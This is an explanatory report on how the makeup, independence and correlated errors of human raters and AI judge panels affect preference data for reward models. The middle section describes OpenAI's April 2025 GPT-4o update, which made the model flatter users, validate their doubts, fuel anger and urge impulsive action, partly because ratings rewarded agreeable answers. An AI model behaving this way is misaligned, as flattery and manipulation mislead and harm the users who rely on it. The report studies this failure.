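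The same arithmetic applies when one person rates many items. Suppose a developer wants to know how often adults prefer the longer of two answers and collects 100,000 labels, each recording one rater's choice on one item. A rater who likes long answers will tend to choose them repeatedly, so labels from the same person are correlated.

Let that correlation be 0.02. If raters choose the longer answer half the time on average, individual raters' rates then typically differ from that average by about 7 percentage points. The data is equivalent to a number of independent labels equal to the total number of labels divided by 1 + (m − 1) × 0.02, where m is the number of labels per rater.

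| Raters | Labels per rater | Total labels | Worth in independent labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2,500 | 100,000 | about 2,000 | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | about 33,600 | 0.3 points |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.2 points |

A developer who treated the 40 raters' 100,000 labels as independent would report a margin of error about seven times too narrow. Asking the same people for another 900,000 would barely help, because the first 100,000 are worth 1,962 independent labels and the full million would be worth only 1,996. The ceiling is the number of raters divided by the correlation, which is 2,000 here.

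These figures apply to estimates about a whole population. Labels from a few people are still useful for covering more prompts. A reward model may learn a great deal about tax law from 2,500 labels by one tax lawyer, but very little about what the public likes.

### Panels of AI judges

Developers also use language models as judges in place of human raters, sometimes in panels that vote. These models make it easy to test the formula, because every model can judge every item. But a developer can't use the correlation between the models' errors to infer the correlation between human raters' errors.

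Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their majority. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their effective number was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Panels of five already had an average effective number of 1.96.

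The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Better aggregation closed little of this gap. Kohli tried giving accurate judges more weight and tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. On four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap. A third method, which used the correlations to choose weights, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

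Using judges from different companies did not help much either. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any two judges. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94. On 1,000 choices between two answers, the task closest to a human rater's, the effective number was 1.99.

Part of the correlation comes from ambiguous items. When people split almost evenly on a pair, the majority label is a poor standard, and nine judges who choose the slightly less popular label all count as wrong. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of pairs on which people disagreed most. But the effective number was only 2.67 even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity is unlikely to be the main explanation.

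Kohli also gives human panels an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, about twice the models' figure, but simulated those panels by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled answers of the hundred people. Labels drawn this way can't influence one another or reflect a habit that particular raters share, so the simulation can't show how dependent real raters are.

In the simulation, ten labels drawn independently for each item counted as only four to six effective votes, because contested items raise every rater's error rate at once. Nine ideal judges would therefore also have scored well below nine on this measure, which makes the models' score of 2.18 slightly less poor than it looks.

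Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found similar overlap among many more models. They compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

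Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers would seem plausible to anyone. A more worrying result is that accurate models had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and designs. Mistakes in the answer keys might explain some of this, because good models would give the same correct answers and be marked wrong. Even so, a developer who builds a panel from the best models available should expect their errors to overlap.

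The figure is even higher for forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By the Kish formula, the three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

### The best case for collecting more

Most developers fit a reward model to all the comparisons at once instead of taking a vote on each item. Such a model can learn from labels that are individually very unreliable, as long as the mistakes are random enough to cancel out, so large numbers of raters can be more useful than they have appeared so far.

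In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11 labels in every 101 were right, compared with the 10 expected by chance. The best network still reached 91% accuracy on clean test images.

This result depended on having enough correct labels. With ten random labels for each correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with fifty it needed about 10,000. Accuracy also held up when Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong digits more common than others, as long as the right digit remained the most common by at least a small margin.

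Reward models also tolerate many careless labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test, when 25% of its training labels were random, and 0.757 when half were. When all the labels were random, it scored 0.532, close to chance.

A developer whose raters are merely careless can therefore compensate by buying more labels. If 70% of people prefer answer A but raters click the wrong button a fifth of the time, A's observed share falls to 62%. A still leads, but establishing that lead with the same confidence takes about three times as many labels. Buying them can be worthwhile when labels are cheap and careful raters are expensive.

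Accuracy scores can hide some of the damage from wrong labels, however. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in randomly chosen pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the average gap between the reward model's scores for preferred and rejected answers halved once about 16% of labels were swapped for one model, or 33% for a larger one. The correlation between score and answer length also rose from 0.16 on clean data to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped, so even a model trained on pure noise tended to favour longer answers.

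Raters' actual mistakes are less evenly spread than random swaps. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that raters disagree more on ambiguous or complex prompts, and it estimates the share of noisy labels at under 4% in one public dataset and 39% in HH-RLHF. A figure as high as 39% may well include many honest differences of taste.

### Why shared bias survives

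A shared bias can do harm when it favours one kind of answer over another, but some shared biases are harmless. If every rater scores every answer one point too high, the reward model is unaffected because, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons show only the differences between scores. *Beyond Binary Preferences* found hardly any loss of performance when researchers shifted ratings systematically.

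Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared the two kinds of error on Anthropic's preference data. They flipped labels either at random or according to the answers' lengths, to simulate raters who believe that shorter is better. They then trained a language model on the altered labels with three methods: direct preference optimisation (DPO), a variant called Dr. DPO meant to cope with noisy labels, and a method of their own. When the flips depended on length and the flip rate was 20% or more, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO, while the new method's performance declined smoothly as the rate rose. In a separate test on another model and dataset, with 20% random flips, Dr. DPO scored almost as well as the new method. Few real pools would follow such a crude rule, but the results suggest that a remedy for noisy labels can fail when the errors follow a pattern.

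When raters share a bias, more data makes the resulting error more certain. Suppose a short answer should score 0.5 points higher than a longer one in the reward model's formula, but the raters' shared taste for length adds 0.8 points to the longer answer. The longer answer then leads by 0.3 points, and 57% of raters choose it. The short answer has about a one in twenty chance of winning a majority by luck in a hundred comparisons, and practically no chance in ten thousand.

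Training the language model can then magnify the bias, turning a taste that slightly distorted the comparisons into the model's most noticeable habit. The error formula describes how wrong the raters are about typical answers, but the model learns to produce whatever scores well, including answers on which the raters' bias is unusually large.

Something like this may have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

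The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

OpenAI blames the ratings only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. It gives no figures for how much the ratings contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more generally that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

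This bias can arise even when users rate answers independently, in separate conversations, because they can still share a liking for being agreed with. In the error formula, that liking is part of b, so collecting twice as many ratings would only have measured it more precisely.

OpenAI's tests before the release relied partly on the same kind of judgment. In a trial with a small number of users, the new model did well on measures that included thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

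The testers were judging whether the model behaved as it should, not just whether they enjoyed its answers, so they were less likely to share the users' bias. A developer that already has a million thumbs ratings may learn more from a few dozen people who answer a different question than from another million thumbs ratings. However, a few testers' unease would often turn out to mean nothing, and it is easier to pick out the right warning in hindsight.

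## Recruiting a diverse pool

Raters who make different mistakes are more useful than raters who all make the same ones, but they are harder to find. People who sign up for online rating work tend to be young, well educated and at ease with computers, so a developer who hires whoever applies will probably get a fairly uniform pool. Survey researchers have long had the same problem. In *Position*, Xu and colleagues suggest borrowing their methods: define the population, set quotas, recruit through several channels, and use weights to correct any remaining imbalance.

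### Whom the data should speak for

The joke about forgetful pensioners could matter to the chatbot's users, to all adults in a country, or to pensioners in particular. Each of these populations needs a different pool of raters. The developer has to choose a population before recruiting, because quotas and weights both require target figures.

For Community Alignment, a public dataset of preferences from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, Meta wanted raters who resembled each country's users of generative AI in age, gender and education (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). It had no figures for users' ethnicity, so it used national ones. Matching users is a reasonable target for a product, but it leaves out people who never use a chatbot and may still be the subject of jokes it generates.

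González Barman and colleagues doubt that any panel could represent the whole world. They also ask whether representation is a goal in itself or only a means to better answers. For a question about the correct dose of paracetamol, it is only a means, so a developer does not need a panel that matches the population's demographics.

Feedback that users volunteer also comes from a particular population, which may not represent the public. People in 193 countries could rate ChatGPT's answers by January 2024, but González Barman and colleagues point out that its users are probably younger and better educated than the public, and that those who rate answers may differ from those who don't. Collecting more ratings from the same kinds of users would not correct for these differences.

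### Which differences to recruit for

A rater pool can't be balanced on every characteristic, because each one added divides the pool into smaller groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which presents safety ratings of chatbot conversations, describes a plan for 120 American raters in twelve groups of ten, formed by crossing three age bands with four ethnic groups. Splitting every group by gender as well would leave five people in each, and adding three levels of education would leave fewer than two.

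The developer has to choose the differences that bear on the task. For the dose, these are differences in training and experience, such as pharmacy, nursing or caring for an elderly parent. For the joke, age is an obvious candidate. Developers often use standard demographic categories because they are easy to ask about, but these categories predict little about how a given person will judge.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this on 147,297 ratings in which 2,614 people judged texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to predict each person's rating. One version was given only the text. Another was also given the rater's age, gender, race and education. A third was given the text and an arbitrary ID number for the rater, which let it learn that person's rating habits.

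When the model predicted how raters in its training data would judge new texts, demographics improved its predictions a little and the rater's ID number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the ID alone. For raters outside the training data, demographics made a negligible difference. The small gain for known raters came mainly from those whose unique combination of traits identified them individually, as an ID number does.

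Quotas are still useful despite this result. Suppose the joke offends 20% of adults under 35 and 40% of those over 55. Knowing someone's age won't help to predict their reaction, since "not offended" is the best guess for both groups. But a pool with too few older people will still underestimate how many adults take offence. Orlikowski and colleagues tested predictions about individuals, not the averages that quotas help to keep accurate. Their result counts against expecting one older woman to speak for older women, or assuming that a pool with mixed demographics must also have mixed habits of judgment.

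Attitudes closer to the task may be more useful, and a pilot can help find them. Before its main survey, Meta asked about 200 people in each of the five countries to judge prepared answers to ten prompts and write their own ideal answers to four more. Two contrasts from earlier research on values around the world stood out. One is between traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, and secular-rational values. The other is between "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, and "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and a say in decisions.

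The main survey then covered 3,000 people per country. Zhang and colleagues found that people within each country differed widely on both contrasts, while the five countries looked similar. They think this may be because the prompts covered everyday topics such as travel and writing. For such prompts, adding a sixth country might widen a pool less than asking recruits how religious they are.

### Quotas and random draws

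Drawing people at random from a complete list of the population is the best method where possible, because it tends to balance even traits nobody thought of. It works only if most of the people drawn agree to take part. Developers rarely have such a list, so they usually recruit from online panels of volunteers. They use quotas to decide how many people of each kind to accept, but this balances only the traits the quotas cover.

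In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, the source of the earlier example about South Africa's president, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used two kinds of quota. They recruited at least 300 people each in Britain and the United States to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas that gave each region of the world a similar number of people. Without those quotas, Europeans and North Americans would have dominated the sample because they made up most of the panel.

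DICES used groups of equal size because its purpose was to compare them. This means the estimate for a small minority can be as precise as the one for the majority, but the average over the whole pool no longer represents the country's population.

| | DICES (main American sample) | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 104 after quality checks | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603 in five countries |
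| Task | Judge the safety of 350 conversations | Score answers from 21 models | Choose the best of four answers |
| Quotas | Equal groups by age and ethnicity | Census match in two countries, regional balance elsewhere | Match to each country's AI users |
| Still uneven | Nearly half the raters were from Generation Z | Too white, Western and educated; English speakers only | Too educated; 69% of Indian raters were men |

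Each of the three projects missed at least one of its targets. For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people and then removed 19 for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. Of the 104 who remained, 49 were in the youngest age band and 27 in the oldest. So it is worth recruiting extra people in every group and counting each group again after the quality checks.

Meta's first round of recruitment, in spring 2025, was so uneven that the company ran a second in the autumn for the groups it had missed. People over 55 had serious trouble with the rating software, and some needed help by live video call, so improving the software might have done more to include them than improving the invitations. Raters also needed some English to follow the instructions, which probably kept out people with less schooling. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 raters balanced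 on age, gender and ethnicity, but gave up on balancing education.

The choice of supplier matters too. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), an earlier study led by Aroyo, found significant differences in safety judgments between raters from different regions and between raters from different annotation platforms. The study was only partly experimental, so the platforms may have attracted different people. Either way, a developer who recruits through one agency may fill every quota and still get raters who judge differently from another agency's raters.

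### Capping each rater's share

A rater pool with a balanced mix of people can still get most of its labels from a few of them. Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, HH-RLHF, came from 115 raters, but Zhang and colleagues note that 28 of them supplied most of the comparisons. Suppose those 28 made 80% of the comparisons in equal shares and the other 87 split the rest equally. Dividing 1 by the sum of everyone's squared shares gives about 43, so the labels would be spread as if 43 people had contributed equally.

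The remedy is to limit how much any one person can contribute. If nobody may supply more than 1% of the labels, the developer needs at least 100 raters, and each can label up to 200 comparisons in a dataset of 20,000. PRISM asked each participant for six conversations. In Community Alignment, the typical rater completed 26, and one person completed 249.

The right cap on each person's labels depends on how the answers will be used. In a poll the cap should be tight, because labels from one person are correlated and additional ones soon add little. When raters apply a style guide, a few experienced people may do the job better than hundreds of beginners. A developer who wants to learn individual tastes needs many labels from each person, and Zhang and colleagues count having them as a strength of their dataset. Caps also cost money, because they require more raters and each new rater needs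 training. Meta, for example, had each rater complete ten practice tasks.

After collecting the labels, the developer can still give less weight to the raters who made the most comparisons, but only if the dataset records who made each one. The public version of Anthropic's data doesn't include that information.

### A reweighting example

If a developer asks 1,000 people whether the pensioner joke offends them, and too many of them are young, the developer can weight each age group's answers. The weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool.

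| Age | Share of adults | Raters | Offended | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 30% | 600 | 20% | 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 |
| 35–54 | 40% | 300 | 30% | 0.40 / 0.30 = 1.33 |
| 55 and over | 30% | 100 | 40% | 0.30 / 0.10 = 3 |

Without weights, 120 + 90 + 40 = 250 people are offended by the joke, or 25%. With weights, the three groups count as 60, 120 and 120, which makes 300, or 30%. The raw figure was five points too low because the people most likely to be offended were the most underrepresented in the pool.

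The correction makes the estimate less precise. Each older rater now counts as much as six younger ones, so one odd reply from an older person shifts the result more. To estimate how many equally weighted replies would be as informative, statisticians square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000² / 1,583, or about 632, so the 1,000 replies are roughly as informative as 632 from a balanced pool. The standard error rises from about 1.4 points to 1.9, which is worth accepting to remove an error of five points.

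Weighting stops being worthwhile when a group is tiny. With only five raters over 55, each would have a weight of 60, and the national estimate would depend heavily on five people's sense of humour. If the pool had no raters over 55, weighting couldn't make up for their absence.

The same weighting method works when training a reward model. The developer multiplies each comparison's log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)) by its rater's weight before summing. The weights should be based on each group's share of the comparisons rather than its share of the raters, or a group that rates quickly will count for too much.

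Reweighting also assumes that the older people in the pool resemble the older people outside it. Meta's experience suggests one way this can fail. The older people who got through the difficult software were probably more comfortable with technology than others their age, and tripling the weight of their answers would not add the views of those who gave up.

### Screening for agreement

The makeup of a rater pool matters most where it is hardest to correct afterwards. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. González Barman and colleagues reproduce the results of a voluntary survey of these contractors, in which 22% of respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. The percentages imply that only 18 or 19 people replied,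 so they are a rough guide to the whole team.

OpenAI screened applicants for agreement with its researchers on which texts to flag as sensitive and how to rank models' answers. It also checked the replies they wrote to sensitive prompts, and asked them how well they could recognise speech that might be sensitive for different groups.

A test like this can narrow a pool even when the applicants are diverse. For example, half the applicants might share the researchers' outlook and agree with them on 85% of items, while the other half see things differently and agree on 65%. If the test has 20 items and the pass mark is 15, about 93% of the first half pass and about 25% of the second. The researchers' outlook is then shared by 79% of the people hired, compared with 50% of the applicants. A longer test with the same 75% pass mark would make the pool even more uniform, because fewer of the second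 half would pass by luck.

Screening raters for agreement with the developer is fine if they are there to apply the developer's own standards, as they were for InstructGPT, but it would ruin a poll. A developer who wants honest disagreement can screen for attention instead. Meta included items with only one relevant answer, so that differences in values couldn't explain a wrong choice. When a prompt asked for a school science essay, for example, the other choices were a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise.

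Outsiders can rarely check any of this for current models. *Position* cites a 2025 analysis by Chalkidis, which found that the developers of major models almost stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. Meta's account of Community Alignment gives unusually full information about the raters, including their political leanings, but it describes a dataset for researchers and doesn't disclose who rates the answers of the company's commercial products.

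The supplier paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on the rater's country and education, which gives some idea of what developers now pay. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour in 2023. Of the American raters, 42% had at least some postgraduate education and 8% had gone no further than secondary school. Developers also pay doctors, programmers and other specialists to judge answers in their own fields. That suits questions like the paracetamol dose, but a developer who pools all its ratings without recording who made them may end up using doctors' ratings to measure what the public finds funny.

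### Does the composition change the results?

PRISM offers the most direct evidence that people's backgrounds affect what the data covers. Kirk and colleagues let participants talk to the models about anything they liked, but asked for some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects. Older people asked more about elections and travel, for instance, and Americans asked about abortion more often than participants in any other region.

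People from different backgrounds also preferred different models. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than in the overall ranking of 21 models, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, ranked seven places higher among Africans. Some of this is probably chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people produced very noisy rankings. Differences in what people asked don't fully explain the disagreement, because seven religious and seven non-religious participants who all asked more or less whether God exists still disagreed about which answers were good.

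To test whether such differences matter, Kirk and colleagues kept the size of the pool fixed and changed who was in it. They drew 100 people at random from the representative American sample, chose the model those people rated highest on average, and measured how much the whole sample liked it. They repeated this many times, and did the same with pools of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over. Each person had about six conversations, so the amount of data was similar each time.

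A group of 100 men chose a worse model for the population than 100 people drawn from the whole population did, and people who weren't men tended to be less happy with the men's choice. Representative groups of 10, 20 or 50 were also more likely than representative groups of 100 to pick a model that people liked less.

A hundred white people, by contrast, seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative hundred did, but non-white people ended up worse off. This may be because, in a mostly white country, leaving out the minority doesn't change the average much, and a more uniform group settles on the majority's favourite more reliably. A developer who checked only the average would conclude that the narrower pool was better.

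The groups chose among finished models, and nobody trained a new one on their ratings, so the experiment can't show how much a reward model would magnify or dampen the difference. No pool could have found a model that suited everybody, because participants preferred even the most popular model at most 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others.

DICES has enough raters per conversation to examine disagreement within groups. Its two samples, one American and one partly Indian, contain more than 2.5 million safety ratings, with roughly 60 to 120 people judging each conversation, whereas most projects use three to five. In the American sample, Latino raters agreed with one another most by a standard measure of reliability. By two other measures, including the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. Because the ranking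 depends on the measure and there were only 13 multiracial raters, these results are weak evidence that any group is more consistent than another. It is safer to conclude that a label from three raters can depend on which three the developer hired.

### Varied raters need varied answers

Even a well-recruited pool of raters can teach a model very little if the answers they judge are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If raters see two secular answers, both religious and non-religious raters can only choose between them on other grounds, such as length or warmth.

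The reward model's formula shows why more raters can't fix this. Let x measure how religious an answer is and β be the weight that the reward model gives to that feature. The feature adds β(x_A − x_B) to answer A's lead over answer B. If both answers are equally secular, this term is zero whatever β is, so such comparisons contain no information about β, however many we collect.

Zhang and colleagues compared models' answers with people's choices to find out how alike the models' answers are. Each of the 15,000 people in their survey saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers per prompt. Two answers leaned towards opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the ordinary reply of Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model from Meta. They then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge which values the replies expressed.

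Nearly all the replies in English were secular-rational and leaned towards self-expression, a region of the map that covered only 41% of people's preferences. Asking a model the same question four times rarely helped, because on average only 15% of these sets contained an answer that expressed traditional values.

The 41% probably overstates the mismatch. People in the survey often chose Llama's ordinary reply, from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Models may therefore sound alike partly because many people like those replies. The main analysis left these choices out because including them would have given people two answers of the same kind and biased the result. With them included, preferences shifted towards self-expression, although a sizeable minority in every country still had the opposite preference.

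Zhang and colleagues tested a simple remedy. Instead of sampling four separate answers, they asked one model to write four together "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. The 15% figure implies that a model answering independently gives a traditional answer about 4% of the time. At that rate, it would have to write some 23 answers per prompt to reach 60%.

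They then checked whether a model could learn more from such sets. Using prompts from PRISM, they collected candidate answers in three ways and had GPT-4o pick whichever best expressed a given value. They trained models on these choices and counted how often the trained model beat the original at expressing that value. A score of 50% means that it had learned nothing. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, using direct preference optimisation after some training on the chosen answers:

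| Value to be learned | One model, asked repeatedly | 21 different models | One model, asked for diverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Using 21 models instead of one helped with only two of the four values, whereas a single instruction helped with all four. The pattern was similar for most but not quite all other combinations of model and method. When the researchers put examples in the small model's prompt instead of training it, the model did slightly worse on survival values with diverse answers than with answers from the 21 models.

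GPT-4o both made the choices and marked the results. This deliberately kept the "rater" constant while the answers varied, but it also meant the rater was unusually consistent and had one simple preference. Real people care about many things at once, and their preferences might be harder to learn. Zhang and colleagues also admit they have shown the benefit for only two contrasts in values. A developer with a different question would need answers that differ in some other way. For the paracetamol question, one answer might give only the limit, another might warn about cold remedies, and a third might suggest a way to keep track of tablets.

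Meta used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. For the first prompt of each conversation, raters saw three deliberately different answers and one ordinary one. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers should therefore be able to use the dataset to repeat the training experiment with human choices.

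### Does diversity beat ability?

A developer with a limited budget may have to choose between varied raters and good ones. A well-known argument for variety comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, people take turns improving a solution to a problem. Each person works until they get stuck, then the next takes over, and the group stops when nobody can improve the solution further. Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a group picked at random can beat an equally large group of the best individual solvers.

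The result follows mostly from its conditions. One condition is that wherever the search gets stuck short of the best solution, some type of solver can improve on it. A large enough random group will include every type, so it can't get stuck. The "best" group comes from a crowd so large that it contains many copies of the single best type, and these copies all get stuck in the same places.

Suppose an answer about paracetamol can have ten kinds of flaw. A pharmacist spots the first eight, and any number of pharmacists who spot the same eight will still miss the other two. A carer who spots only the last six and a receptionist who spots only the first five will find all ten between them, even though each spots fewer than the pharmacist.

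The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is trivial and can't support conclusions about real groups of people. Her criticism seems right when it comes to hiring raters. Real pharmacists differ, and a second one who has worked in a children's hospital might well spot the ninth flaw. The theorem doesn't make the fair comparison, which is between a mixed group and a group of experts who differ from one another.

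The model also has people take turns improving a solution rather than vote on one. Everyone in it recognises an improvement on sight, so nobody undoes a colleague's good work. But when raters choose between two answers, the others can outvote the carer even if she alone has seen a dangerous gap.

The relay is closer to a review in which raters write down the flaws they notice and others check each one. A developer running such a review can invite people who miss most flaws, because only one rater has to notice a given flaw and a mistaken report wastes only the time it takes to reject it.

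## Keeping judgments independent

Raters who check one another's findings can pool what they know, but they can also start to repeat one another. This rarely requires pressure, because a colleague's choice, an average score or a chatbot's verdict is useful information. A sensible rater who can see it will use it, so the dataset may never record the rater's own judgment.

### How two raters can decide for a hundred

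Suppose raters take turns comparing two answers about paracetamol, and each can see the earlier choices. Only answer A gives the correct dose. The raters all want to choose correctly. Each would do so 70% of the time if judging alone, and they know this about one another.

1. Ann thinks B is correct. She has nothing else to go on, so she chooses B.
2. Ben also thinks B is correct, and chooses it. If he had favoured A, his reading and Ann's would have cancelled out, and he would presumably have trusted his own.
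3. Chloe thinks A is correct, but she can tell that Ann and Ben both favoured B. With two readings against one, all equally reliable, B looks 70% likely to be correct. She chooses B.
4. Dev realises that Chloe would have chosen B whatever she thought, so her choice tells him nothing. He has Ann's and Ben's readings to set against his own, just as Chloe did, and he chooses B whatever he thinks.

Everyone after Dev does the same. This is an information cascade, which the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch modelled in 1992. Chloe had read the answers correctly, but the dataset records her as another vote for B.

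If each rater is right 70% of the time, the first two are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, and the next two raters judge as if they were the first. Eventually a pair agrees and later raters copy its answer, which is wrong with probability 9/(9 + 49), or about 16%. A queue of a hundred raters is therefore right about 84% of the time, the same as a majority vote of five raters who work alone, whereas a majority vote of a hundred who work alone would almost never be wrong.

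The queue would also look like the better pool, because its members would agree almost unanimously while a hundred independent raters would split about 70 to 30. A developer who judged quality by agreement would wrongly choose the queue.

Real raters don't reason as neatly as Chloe and Dev. Some will trust their own reading more than raters in the model do, which helps the pool. Others will count Chloe's vote as a third independent opinion and be too confident in the wrong answer.

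### Scores that raters can see

A running total can influence raters even if they never see who voted for what. The researcher Sinan Aral explains in MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* that ordinary voting records can't show how much, since a comment's high score may reflect its quality or lucky early votes that attracted more. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) separated these two causes by randomly manipulating ratings over five months on a news site where readers vote on comments. The study covered 101,281 comments.

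An artificial positive rating on a comment made later readers 32% more likely to rate it positively, and it raised final ratings by 25% on average. Readers tended to correct an artificial negative rating. If the two effects were equal and opposite, they would roughly cancel out across many items in a rater pool, but this asymmetry would push scores up overall.

Some of the effect came from extra people deciding to vote, which can't happen when a developer assigns each item to particular raters, so the 25% figure is a poor guide to how much a visible score would distort paid ratings. But readers' opinions also changed, and paid raters could be swayed in the same way.

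The news site had no true score to compare with, but *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) used questions with known answers, such as the length of the Swiss–Italian border and the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The 144 participants, all students from ETH Zürich, sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12 and answered each of six questions five times. For two questions they saw nobody else's estimates, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw everyone's estimates. They were paid only for accuracy, so they earned nothing for agreeing with each other.

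When students could see other people's estimates, their own estimates moved closer together, but their collective error did not fall significantly. Their confidence also rose more than when they could not see others' estimates.

Lorenz and colleagues also checked how near the truth lay to the middle of each group's estimates. When students had seen others' estimates, the range around the middle had to extend about one more estimate on each side to include the truth. A group could even converge on a wrong value, so that the full range of its estimates no longer included the right one. In that case, the spread of ratings would mislead a developer who uses it to judge how sure the raters are.

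The groups' central estimates improved slightly, if anything, when students saw the average, so the experiment doesn't show that social influence made them worse. Lorenz and colleagues think this may be due to the questions they chose, because a few enormous guesses pulled the averages up while most students had guessed too low. For Switzerland's population density, the average first guess was 2,644 people per square kilometre, and the true figure was 184.

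Page's theorem states that the average individual error equals the group's error plus the diversity of its estimates. Diversity fell a great deal and the group's error hardly changed, so the students must have become more accurate on average. A manager who checked them one at a time would have concluded that sharing estimates worked well, although it had hardly improved the group's estimate.

### A source that everyone consults

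Raters who never see one another's work can still copy the same source. Suppose nine raters each judge doses correctly 80% of the time. If they work independently, their majority is right 98% of the time. If three of them instead ask the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time, and adopt its answer, the majority is right 93% of the time. If five do so, the majority is right only 80% of the time, because five identical votes decide the result however the other four raters vote.

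Each rater's own accuracy stays at 80%, so testing raters one by one on questions with known answers would not reveal the sharp rise in the error correlation ρ.

Developers sometimes introduce a common influence on raters by showing them a model's suggested label to save time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this practice in a preregistered study with 410 raters. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccines, using 20 themes such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

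One set of raters worked unaided. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, as text that named AI as the source, or as labels already highlighted on the screen.

| | Unaided raters | Raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap when all five raters had to agree | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's measured performance (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
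| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

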